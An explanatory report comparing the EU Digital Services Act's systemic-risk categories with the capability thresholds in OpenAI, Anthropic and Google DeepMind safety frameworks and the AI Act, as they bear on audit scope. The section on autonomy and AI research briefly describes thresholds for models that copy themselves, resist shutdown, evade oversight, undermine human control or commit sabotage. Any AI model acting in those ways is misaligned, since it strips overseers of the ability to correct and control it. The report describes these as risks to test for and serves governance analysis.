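# Content-Harm and Capability-Based Risk Categories in AI Audit Scope

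## What an audit's scope is, and how risk categories shape it

In an audit, a person or firm independent of an organisation checks what the organisation does, or what it says about itself, against a standard fixed beforehand, and then reports a conclusion. The familiar kind is the audit of company accounts. Very large online services in the EU now undergo audits too, and the companies that build the most advanced AI models face related assessments. These audits and assessments examine danger to the public rather than money.

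An auditor can't examine everything, so the rules behind an audit name the risks to look for. Two kinds of list matter for AI in the EU. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries such as social networks and search engines, lists harms that a very large service may do to people and society. AI developers' own safety policies and the rules under the EU's AI Act concentrate on dangerous things that a model may be able to do or help someone do. A *content-harm category* is a class of risk defined by the harm a service does, whatever technical ability produced it. (The label is convenient shorthand, since the DSA's categories also cover harmful design, such as features that foster addiction.) A *capability category* is a class of risk defined by a dangerous ability, such as making a biological weapon.

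### Scope, criteria, evidence and assurance

Most of the working vocabulary comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how auditors must carry out DSA audits.

*Audit scope* means the obligations, systems, period and risks that an audit examines. Before a DSA audit begins, the company and the auditor sign an agreement that lists every obligation the audit will cover, and the auditor attaches it to the report. Each audit period starts when the previous one ends, leaving no gap.

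*Audit criteria* are the standards against which the auditor judges compliance. The DSA requires companies to assess risks "diligently", and the auditor has to turn that word into criteria that can be checked. To do so, the auditor relies on the company's description of its internal controls, including the indicators and benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The company therefore influences the standards by which it is judged. An auditor who thinks the benchmarks are poor can add remarks about them to an otherwise favourable conclusion.

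*Audit evidence* is any information that supports the auditor's conclusions, whether it comes from documents, databases, interviews or tests. It has to be relevant, sufficient and, in the auditor's professional judgement, reliable.

The auditor must reach *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024) explains this as confidence that the audit has not overlooked any misstatements, meaning omissions, misrepresentations or errors. The auditor sets a materiality threshold, beyond which errors or deviations would reasonably affect the result, so small errors do not count against a company. The auditor then reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each obligation. Under the European Commission's rules, a single negative conclusion on an obligation makes the overall opinion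 on the company's legal obligations negative.

A clean audit gives confidence only about the risks within its scope. It provides no evidence about a risk that the obligations leave out, so the wording of the risk categories matters a great deal.

### The two regimes

The DSA's strictest rules apply only to *designated services*, which are online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally placed under those rules. Article 34, in the adopted text from the Council of the EU, requires their providers to identify, analyse and assess "systemic risks", which the law lists in four categories of harm, from the spread of illegal content to damage to elections and to health. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Providers must also pay for an independent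 audit at least once a year, according to the summary *Digital Services Act* on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database. The auditor gets access to data, staff and systems, and the provider publishes the report three months after the audit ends.

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, started from rules they wrote themselves. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and the ability of AI to improve itself. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a tracked capability must carry a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (AI has to add something to existing dangers), and either instantaneous or irremediable. The last criterion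 excludes harms that build up slowly and can be repaired, however many people they affect.

The EU's AI Act has since made part of this a legal requirement. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act as regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks, such as the language model underneath a chatbot. Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), developers of the most capable of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

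"Systemic risk" means something different in the AI Act than in the DSA. In the AI Act, the term refers to a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, significantly affects the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products other companies build on the model.

Article 55 does not require a yearly independent audit. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send a safety framework and a model report to the European Commission, which can act on them. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. "Audit" is a slightly loose term for much of what happens on the capability side, because often the developer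 tests its own model and the regulator reads the result.

### How a company comes under each law

The DSA applies its strictest rules to companies whose services have at least 45 million average monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, regardless of how advanced their technology is. The Commission must adjust this threshold if the population changes by 5% or more. A service that stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year loses its designation.

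The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page as of 27 July 2026. A lower threshold of 10^23 helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption applies even if the model has no users. Developers must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, as the Act defines it, while they are still developing it, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases.

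Both numbers are proxies for things that are harder to measure: the audience of 45 million for the damage a service could do to a society, and the 10^25 operations for a model's ability. A service must have 45 million users to be designated under the DSA, but the computing figure is only a presumption. The Commission may also designate a model below that figure if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

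The computing figure has drawn the heavier criticism. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. A threshold that so many models pass is a poor way to identify the frontier ones. Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. The July text still had the old number.

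Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the principle of a compute threshold as well as the number. They read the Act as requiring both high-impact capabilities and an actual systemic risk, so training compute alone should not decide whether a model qualifies. They also oppose tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, because older and smaller ones can do widespread harm. For example, people use image generators well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures. They judge the DSA the better law on this point, since it has no "most advanced" condition. Their argument seems right for harm to the public, but it is less persuasive for dangers that only a very capable model could create, where waiting until the model had a large audience would be too late.

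### What a category settles for the auditor

Suppose a chatbot tells a million people the wrong voting date shortly before an election. Even an old, fairly weak model could make this error, which does damage because so many people receive it. Now suppose a chatbot gives one skilled person real help towards a biological weapon in a private conversation. Here the danger depends on how much the model can add to what that person already knows.

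The category determines what the auditor examines. DSA risks arise from the design, functioning or use of a *service*, so an auditor following up the voting-date error would look well beyond the language model. Article 34 covers content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices, as well as regional and linguistic differences, which could be relevant here because the wrong date may have appeared in only one language. Under a capability category, the auditor focuses on the *model*. An assessor worried about the weapon conversation would want to know what the model can do for an expert, which matters for every product that runs on it. Hacker and colleagues draw the same contrast between the DSA, which is concerned with risks that spread horizontally among users, and the AI Act, which is concerned with risks that pass vertically from a model into the services built on it.

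What would count as a finding differs too. Under the DSA, the auditor judges whether the company met its obligations, so a company could pass in a year when a million voters were misinformed, or fail in a year when nothing went wrong. The auditor checks whether the company identified false election information as a risk of its service, weighed the probability and severity of that risk sensibly, and tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor also compares the situation before and after the company's countermeasures to judge whether they were effective.

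Under a capability category, the central finding is that the model has reached a level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards, or that the developer cannot show it has not. This finding does not require that anyone was harmed or that the developer broke a rule. The voting-date error would not count, since giving a wrong date is hardly a dangerous ability. The weapon conversation might fall under the DSA, whose list of risks includes effects on public security, but a single private exchange fits poorly with a law concerned with services at scale.

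The Commission can designate a service only after it reaches 45 million users. The first audited period begins four months after the company is notified of its designation, and the European Commission's rules allow a year from the start of that period for the report. The first report may therefore arrive sixteen months after the notice, when an error from the first weeks of the period could be nearly a year old. The DSA's one earlier check requires providers to assess risks before they launch any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, but the auditor checks only afterwards whether they did.

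Capability testing can come before release, and it has to when a model might help someone build a weapon, because a report months later could not undo that help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that after several days of internal evaluations of Astra, then an upcoming model, it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities as its framework defines them. A DSA audit has no equivalent stage before release, because a model without users is not yet part of any designated service.

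### The categories side by side

The table sets the DSA's list beside OpenAI's own list of capabilities and the four *specified systemic risks*, in the AI Act's sense of the term, that developers who sign the EU's code must always assess. OpenAI works with both capability lists. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets the code and a Californian law on frontier AI, covers the code's four risks. The categories OpenAI tracks have also changed. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, tracked persuasion and model autonomy, neither of which is a tracked category under that name today.

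The DSA entry in each row is not equivalent to the entries in the other two columns. The third row comes closest to a match, since Hacker and colleagues see some overlap between harmful manipulation and the risks that the DSA already covers.

| DSA: content-harm categories | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: capability categories | EU code: specified systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
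| Harm to fundamental rights | Cybersecurity | Cyber offence |
| Harm to civic discourse, elections and public security | None (persuasion in the first version) | Harmful manipulation |
| Gender-based violence; harm to public health, minors and personal well-being | AI self-improvement | Loss of control over a model |

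## The Digital Services Act's four categories of systemic risk

The DSA entries in that table abbreviate points (a) to (d) of Article 34(1), which recitals 80 to 83 explain. (Recitals are the paragraphs before an EU law's articles, which guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.) The four points are a minimum, so providers may add categories. Meta's assessments of Facebook and Instagram, for example, have an extra category for content and behaviour that deceives or defrauds users, according to *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026).

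### What the four points cover

Point (a) is the spread of illegal content through the service. The DSA relies on other EU and national laws to define what is illegal, so the same post can be illegal in one country but not in another. Recital 80, in the text from the Council of the EU, includes the sale of dangerous or counterfeit goods and illegally traded animals in this category, along with child sexual abuse material and hate speech. Providers have to assess the risk even if their terms and conditions permit the material.

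Under point (a), the spread of illegal content is itself a risk, so nobody has to show that the content did any damage. The other three points cover "actual or foreseeable negative effects", so providers also have to consider harm that has not happened yet.

Point (b) concerns fundamental rights and names seven from the EU's Charter: human dignity, private and family life, data protection, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, the rights of the child, and consumer protection. The words "in particular" precede the list, so the other Charter rights count too. Recital 81 adds that people can misuse a service's complaints system, for example by sending false notices to silence someone, so taking a post down can itself be the harm. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which the national DSA regulators work together, quotes a Facebook assessment that treats both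 removing permitted posts and failing to remove forbidden ones as risks to free expression.

Point (c) covers civic discourse, electoral processes and public security. Recital 82 barely clarifies this category, because it is a single sentence that repeats the list and adds "democratic processes".

Point (d) covers gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and "serious negative consequences" for a person's physical and mental well-being. The word "serious" applies only to well-being, so on a plain reading a milder negative effect on the protection of minors also counts. Such risks can come from, for example, coordinated health disinformation or interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions (Recital 83).

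The four categories overlap heavily. A sexual deepfake of a woman standing for parliament could be illegal content, a breach of her privacy, an attack on the election and gender-based violence. A provider doesn't have to choose just one category, but two providers may classify the same harm under different ones.

### How Article 34(2) ties harms to design

Article 34(2) lists the parts of a service that an auditor would look at after the voting-date error, such as content moderation, advertising and differences between languages, and requires providers to examine them for every risk on the Act's list. It also covers recommender systems (the software that chooses what each user sees), other relevant algorithms, and the content and enforcement of the provider's terms and conditions. Providers must also consider deliberate manipulation of the service, such as through fake accounts, and the fast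 and wide spread of illegal or forbidden material.

Fraudsters commit investment scams, but Article 34(2) directs providers to examine factors they control that can make the harm worse, including their advertising systems, moderation and enforcement of their rules. Civil society groups told the European Board for Digital Services that scammers carry on when providers remove individual advertisements but leave the accounts and networks behind them in place. Groups also reported gaps in moderation outside English, which make discrimination more likely to go unnoticed in some languages.

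Article 34(1) covers how people use a service as well as how it is designed, so a provider can't dismiss a harm just because malicious users caused it. Watolla thinks X's 2024 assessment shifts too much responsibility from the company to its users. In it, X described many of its risks as extensions of offline ones and warned that bad actors may stay a step ahead.

The list of factors in Article 34(2) is also not exhaustive. The Board repeatedly discusses monetisation policies, the rules on how people earn money from what they post, although the article does not name them.

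### New features and "critical impact"

The DSA requires providers to assess risks at least once a year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a "critical impact". Providers send the resulting report to the Commission and the national regulator, and later publish it. They do not need permission under the DSA to launch the feature.

The law does not define "critical", and the provider makes the first judgement. The European Board for Digital Services states the test both with and without the word in the same report. Without it, almost any change to a feed would qualify. The test also depends on the risks the provider has already identified under Article 34, so a company that overlooked a risk in its yearly assessment could overlook it again when it launches a feature that worsens it.

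The wording covers more than features that increase risk. A new age check might considerably reduce the danger to children while creating a privacy problem for everyone who has to prove their age. The text seems to require an assessment for that check as much as for a new image generator.

### What the list does not contain

The DSA does not define "systemic risk". CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, notes that the AI Act does, and that people generally take the DSA's term to mean risks that affect society pervasively.

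The DSA sets an exact threshold for the size of a service, but no level of severity at which a risk becomes systemic. Providers must take severity and probability into account, and recital 79 suggests that they consider how many people a risk could affect, whether the effect would be irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation.

The third gap is the lack of a common measure. Watolla compared the social media companies' assessments and found that each had built its own. X divides severity into scope, scale and remediability. Google uses only scope and remediability, while TikTok adds the nature of the impact and the group affected. Google has no numerical scale for severity. Snapchat's scale has three levels, Pinterest's has four, and those of LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X have five.

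The results are hard to compare. In its 2024 assessment, Facebook put child sexual abuse material at tier 5 before countermeasures, hate speech at tier 4 and intellectual property infringement at tier 2. After countermeasures, all three were at tier 2. Pinterest rated its risk of illegal content as medium before countermeasures and low afterwards. These figures, which are also an auditor's starting material, don't show which service is safer, or whether Facebook's countermeasures really reduced the risk of child sexual abuse material to the same level as that of intellectual property infringement.

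### Two boundary cases

A statement that gives the wrong voting date falls under point (c). The European Board for Digital Services lists the large-scale spread of incorrect election dates as a recurrent risk. The statement need not be illegal, since recital 84 directs providers to consider legal information that contributes to a listed risk. It also need not be intended to deceive.

Democracy Reporting International, a group that works on elections, told the Board that several chatbots had given inaccurate, misleading or invented answers about candidates, procedures and eligibility to vote. None of them consistently sent users to official sources, even though the questions were ordinary. Whether a chatbot sends people to the electoral authority is a design decision of the kind Article 34(2) covers.

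Misinforming a million voters would meet all of recital 79's suggested criteria, because they can't vote again once the election is over. An error that reached two hundred people in one small town might decide a local election, but the DSA gives no way to tell whether an error on that scale is systemic.

Interpretations also differ on how far civic discourse extends beyond elections. The Board warns that it is "not a catch-all category" for speech that makes public debate unpleasant or adversarial. In *From First to Second Iteration*, the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD urge platforms to read civic discourse more broadly than election integrity. These positions can be reconciled, since a platform could examine whether its feed rewards outrage without treating any particular opinion as a risk.

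Addictive design can fall within these categories when it involves no harmful content. For example, an endless feed of cooking videos might play the next clip automatically and send notifications at night. Even if every video were lawful and accurate, the feed would fall under point (d), because recital 83 refers to behavioural addictions. For children, it would also fall under point (b), because recital 81 mentions interfaces that may cause addictive behaviour.

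The European Board for Digital Services accepts this reading, writing that recommender systems built around engagement may lead to addiction-like behaviour even without harmful content. The problem also extends beyond social media. Shein named unlimited scrolling as a possible risk on its marketplace. Some civil society groups pointed out that features that are harmless on their own can cause harm in combination, so a provider that assesses its features one at a time may miss that harm.

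It is hard to decide how much use is too much. XVideos, a pornographic site, listed compulsive viewing as a concern but noted that researchers have declined to classify it as an addiction. For adults, the effect on well-being must also be serious, and the law does not specify how much harm, such as lost sleep, would qualify.

### The risks that recur

Article 35(2) requires the Board to report every year on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks, broken down by member state where applicable. The Board published its first report on 18 November 2025. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, which reprints the official announcement, lists the key findings as risks to mental health and to minors, the impact of generative AI, and challenges to intellectual property on marketplaces. The Polish regulator's summary, UKE's *First report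 of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, also mentions dangerous or counterfeit products and the addictive nature of social media.

The journalist Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, highlighted terrorist content, child abuse material and violent attacks on women, which the EU report described as present on almost all platforms. Companies and civil society groups also both worried that recommender systems promote harmful material because it keeps people engaged.

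The second report, of 1 July 2026, draws on assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines. Every provider reported risks from illegal content, and nearly all reported illegal, unsafe or restricted products. The European Board for Digital Services lists among the most prominent and recurrent risks financial scams, particularly in advertising, and risks to minors, including grooming, harmful content, unsafe account settings and addictive design. Generative AI appears under most of the headings, usually because it makes older harms easier to commit, such as fake reviews, false celebrity endorsements, or nude pictures made from ordinary photographs.

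A "recurrent" risk here is one that companies and outside groups often reported. The Board did not count how often the harm occurred or rank the risks. Watolla criticised the first report for not comparing how prominent each risk was across services and countries. The same criticism applies to the second report, which again presents the risks in the order of Article 34. Watolla also misread the first report as covering only risks that had already materialised. In the sentence Watolla quotes, the Board states that it is not giving an overview of such risks.

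### Are the categories too vague?

Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, compares Article 34(1) to a list in a story by Jorge Luis Borges that sorts animals into classes such as "stray dogs" and "belonging to the emperor". Griffin objects that "civic discourse" and "public security" have no agreed meaning, so someone must define them before anyone can assess risks to them. Companies do this first, because they write the assessments, and the Commission then influences the definitions through its guidance and enforcement. Academics and campaigners can object, but they have far less money and often depend on the companies for data. Griffin does not deny that the harms are real, but argues that no neutral method exists for defining, measuring and responding to them.

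Point (d) covers risks to the protection of minors, which people can interpret in very different ways. Feminist critics may cite it against content that promotes narrow standards of beauty, and homophobic campaigners may cite it to keep information about gay people away from children.

Griffin also expects the arrangement to suit the companies. A provider is unlikely to conclude that its core business is the risk and that it should close. Because each company assesses only its own service, some harms don't fit naturally into any assessment. For example, one platform may reasonably ban sexual content to protect children, but if every major platform does so, adults such as sex workers lose much of their freedom of expression online.

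Disinformation is one risk that people have read into the law. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* notes that Articles 34 and 35 never mention it, although several recitals do. Researchers, journalists and officials had spent years establishing it as a danger, and in February 2025 a code on disinformation became the DSA's first official code of conduct. The same article describes how, at the start of the war in Gaza, Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, publicly encouraged platforms to remove more disinformation and Hamas-related content. Civil society organisations feared that he was pushing companies to suppress speech that officials found objectionable.

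The Board's reports give Griffin some support. The first heavily stressed freedom of expression, which Scott read as a tactical answer to American accusations of censorship. The second opens with the protection of minors, the Board's top working priority for the year. The emphasis shifted this much without any change to the text of Article 34. This is weak evidence of political influence, since the Board may have been responding to real public concern about children online.

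Defenders of an open list can answer that a closed one would be worse. *Making systemic risk assessments work* argues that the Commission should provide a procedure for civil society to refine substantive standards over time rather than define them itself, because guarantees of free expression bind the Commission directly. A precise official definition of bad civic discourse would give a future commissioner more power over speech than Breton had. Griffin concedes that governments can abuse prescriptive rules on online media and that open wording leaves room for new technology.

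Article 34's open wording has already allowed the Board to discuss chatbots and apps that "undress" people in photographs, though the article mentions neither. The vagueness has not stopped outside researchers either. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, found that they were able and willing to supply possible cases, and that many of their difficulties were practical rather than conceptual.

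Leaving the choice of harms open is easier to defend than leaving their measurement open. A shared severity scale would let people compare hate speech on Facebook with hate speech on TikTok, though it would not settle what good civic discourse is. Griffin's warning about standard metrics still matters, because a simple error rate would not show that a wrongful account suspension does much more damage to someone whose income depends on the account.

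On 28 May 2026, the Commission made its first finding of non-compliance under the risk-assessment rules, deciding that the marketplace Temu had failed to diligently assess the risk of illegal products and the resulting harm to consumers. The Commission did not have to interpret the disputed terms, because other laws determine which products are illegal. In a case about civic discourse, it would have to decide what "civic discourse" means.

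## Capability categories in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks cover far fewer risks than Article 34 does, but they describe each risk in more detail. Twelve developers have published such a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The paper puts capability thresholds first among the elements these frameworks share. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards.

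The thresholds change often. OpenAI's thresholds come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was replacing the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its fifth version of the year. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, and the company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) applied the framework's levels to a new model in October.

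### How a risk gets onto a list

Of the three companies, OpenAI has the most explicit admission test. A capability becomes a tracked category only if it creates a risk that meets all five of the criteria listed earlier, and OpenAI gives each of them a specific meaning:

- *Plausible*: someone can trace a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests whose results closely track the potential for that harm.
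- *Severe*: the harm would be the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- *Net new*: nobody could achieve the same outcome, at that scale and cost and with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

These criteria exclude much of what the DSA covers. Investment scams are frequent and costly, but criminals ran them long before 2021, so they are "net new" only if AI greatly changes their scale or cost. A chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it harms them over months, and the company can change the product, so this harm fails the last criterion. A fake nude picture might meet that criterion, because the subject suffers at once and may never get the picture off the internet, but it fails the severity criterion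 because each picture harms one person. OpenAI doesn't say whether it would count the harm to ten thousand separate victims together.

The criteria can also exclude extremely dangerous capabilities. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked list to its "research categories", partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI studies the capabilities in these categories but doesn't set thresholds for them. It also dropped persuasion from the tracked list, saying the risk did not fit the criteria.

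Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to do so. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had refined these levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, although it does not quantify either term.

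Anthropic promises to explain in its regular risk reports how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess, but it has not published a list of criteria like OpenAI's. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

All three companies have other policies for lesser harms. A scam or a fake nude picture may well break a company's usage rules, but an assessor who checks only the safety framework wouldn't look for it.

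### Biological and chemical weapons

A model reaches High, OpenAI's lower threshold, if it gives novices with a basic technical background "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. A model reaches Critical, the upper threshold, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents in the US health authorities' most dangerous class. It also reaches Critical if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help, using equipment connected to it.

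Anthropic's first threshold resembles OpenAI's High. It covers models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model crosses the second threshold if it can take the place of a world-leading specialist on a well-funded team, perhaps one with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of a few hundred such specialists to develop a new weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

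Google DeepMind describes its critical level in terms of "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives an attacker. To reach this level, a model must give actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". The threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI researches these risks but sets no threshold for them.

The companies measure this help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for its second threshold, with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps developers from dismissing each small improvement as harmless because it adds little to the previous model. The drawback is that a model can cross a threshold even if it adds nothing to what people can already get from a competitor.

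### Cyber attack

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold when it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber attacks, for example by running entire operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

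Google DeepMind's critical level is much less specific. A model reaches it by providing enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The threshold doesn't define what the model must be able to do, so test designers have to decide.

Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. The company's risk reports must cover at least the four threats the policy lists, so they can also assess cyber attacks. But someone who checked Anthropic's models only against the published thresholds could not reach a finding about hacking, however good the models were at it.

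### Autonomy and AI that does AI research

The companies worry about models that speed up AI research because faster research could bring every other dangerous ability closer. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if its effect equals giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it fully automates AI research, as indicated by either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace lasting several months.

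Anthropic's threshold has two alternative tests. One is whether its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is whether AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double speed, two years of progress happen in one, so the improvement is 9 × 9 = 81 times.

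Google DeepMind has one critical level for AI that has already sped up AI progress substantially compared with the past, and another for AI that can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities at about the same cost. The first level is defined by an outcome, so an assessor would look at the company's rate of progress as well as the model's test results.

OpenAI's research categories cover most of what it formerly called model autonomy, including whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. The other two companies have thresholds for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind's tracked level covers a model whose understanding of its situation and ability to evade basic oversight are good enough that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

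Anthropic's version also depends on how people use the model. It applies to AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely through sabotage. The same model could therefore meet the threshold in an AI company that lets it run experiments but not in an office that uses it to summarise meetings. This is why Anthropic calls the items on its list "capability or usage" thresholds.

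### What crossing a threshold triggers

| | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyber attack | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before outside release | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The same | The same |
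| Anthropic | Keep or strengthen current filters, access controls and security; at the second threshold, extend them to more uses | No threshold | Ambitious security projects, full logs of AI development, alignment tests, published risk reports |
| Google DeepMind, critical levels | Safety case and internal approval before outside release; security level 2+ | The same | Safety case and internal approval before outside release or high-risk internal use; security level 3 or 4 |

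A *safety case* is a checkable argument that a company has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from the research organisation RAND for protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards. Google DeepMind carries out periodic risk assessments at its tracked level for misalignment. Anthropic reports on its models' behaviour and its own monitoring when the models cross the corresponding threshold.

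*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the one for cyber. That threshold matters more than the others because cyber is the only category in which reaching High triggers safeguards against misalignment. If OpenAI set it too high, a model could come into wide use inside the company without those safeguards.

The companies themselves decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve the risk reports. The critique *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited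 outside accountability.

Competitors' behaviour can also affect which safeguards a developer requires. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind may judge the added risk of a release to be low when similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public.

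Anthropic has changed its position the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't promise to follow alone. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained.

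The change leaves an outside assessor with less to check, though Anthropic may be right about competition. An assessor can establish whether a company kept an unconditional promise to pause, but can't use a recommendation to the industry to test Anthropic's own conduct in the same way.

### The private weapons conversation

In the case from the first section, a chatbot gives one skilled person real help towards a biological weapon. That conversation doesn't show that the model has reached OpenAI's High threshold, which concerns help to novices, because advice that is useful to a trained biologist might mean nothing to someone with only basic knowledge. If the weapon uses a known agent, the case also doesn't meet the expert half of the Critical threshold, which requires a new threat.

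The conversation should still prompt an assessor to investigate whether the model could also guide a novice, and how much its help would add to what a novice could have done in 2021. OpenAI tests capability on a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so an ordinary refusal would not lower the result.

If OpenAI had already rated the model High, it would have promised safeguards against misuse. The same conversation, if it were a real exchange that got past those safeguards, would instead be evidence that they had failed.

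### The argument for capability categories

The case for this approach rests on three premises: society can't wait for a catastrophe before acting to prevent it, a model has a dangerous ability before anyone does harm with it, and developers can test for that ability before release. If all three are true, the right time to require safeguards is when a test finds the ability.

The danger of waiting for harm before acting is clearest for biological weapons. OpenAI warns that a new agent in the most dangerous class could kill millions of people and that society would have few safeguards against it. A DSA auditor can compare the situation before and after a countermeasure, but nobody could responsibly collect the "before" figures for a biological weapon. OpenAI accepts that such risks may call for significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

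The main objection to capability thresholds is that developers have to guess where the danger begins when a harm has no precedent. Anthropic's revisions show how unsettled these guesses are. It rewrote its automated-research threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July, acknowledging that it had been difficult to put into practice. In May it also revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust the exact position of any threshold, but a weaker reason to have none, because a company without thresholds would still be guessing and would be less open about it.

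Ability comes before harm almost by definition, since a model can't give help it is incapable of giving. Google DeepMind relies on this when it treats a model below its capability levels as an acceptable risk for further development or release, because such a model should lack the ability to contribute substantially to the severe or significant harm in question.

However, a model's capabilities are a poor guide to how much harm will follow, which also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well others can defend themselves. Google DeepMind partly accounts for this by considering the size of a release and the record of past misuse when it judges the remaining risk. It also recommends only moderate security for models with dangerous cyber skills, partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model. Showing that a model lacks a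 capability works well for ruling out a catastrophe that requires rare expertise, but is of little use for assessing harms that an old, weak model is enough to cause.

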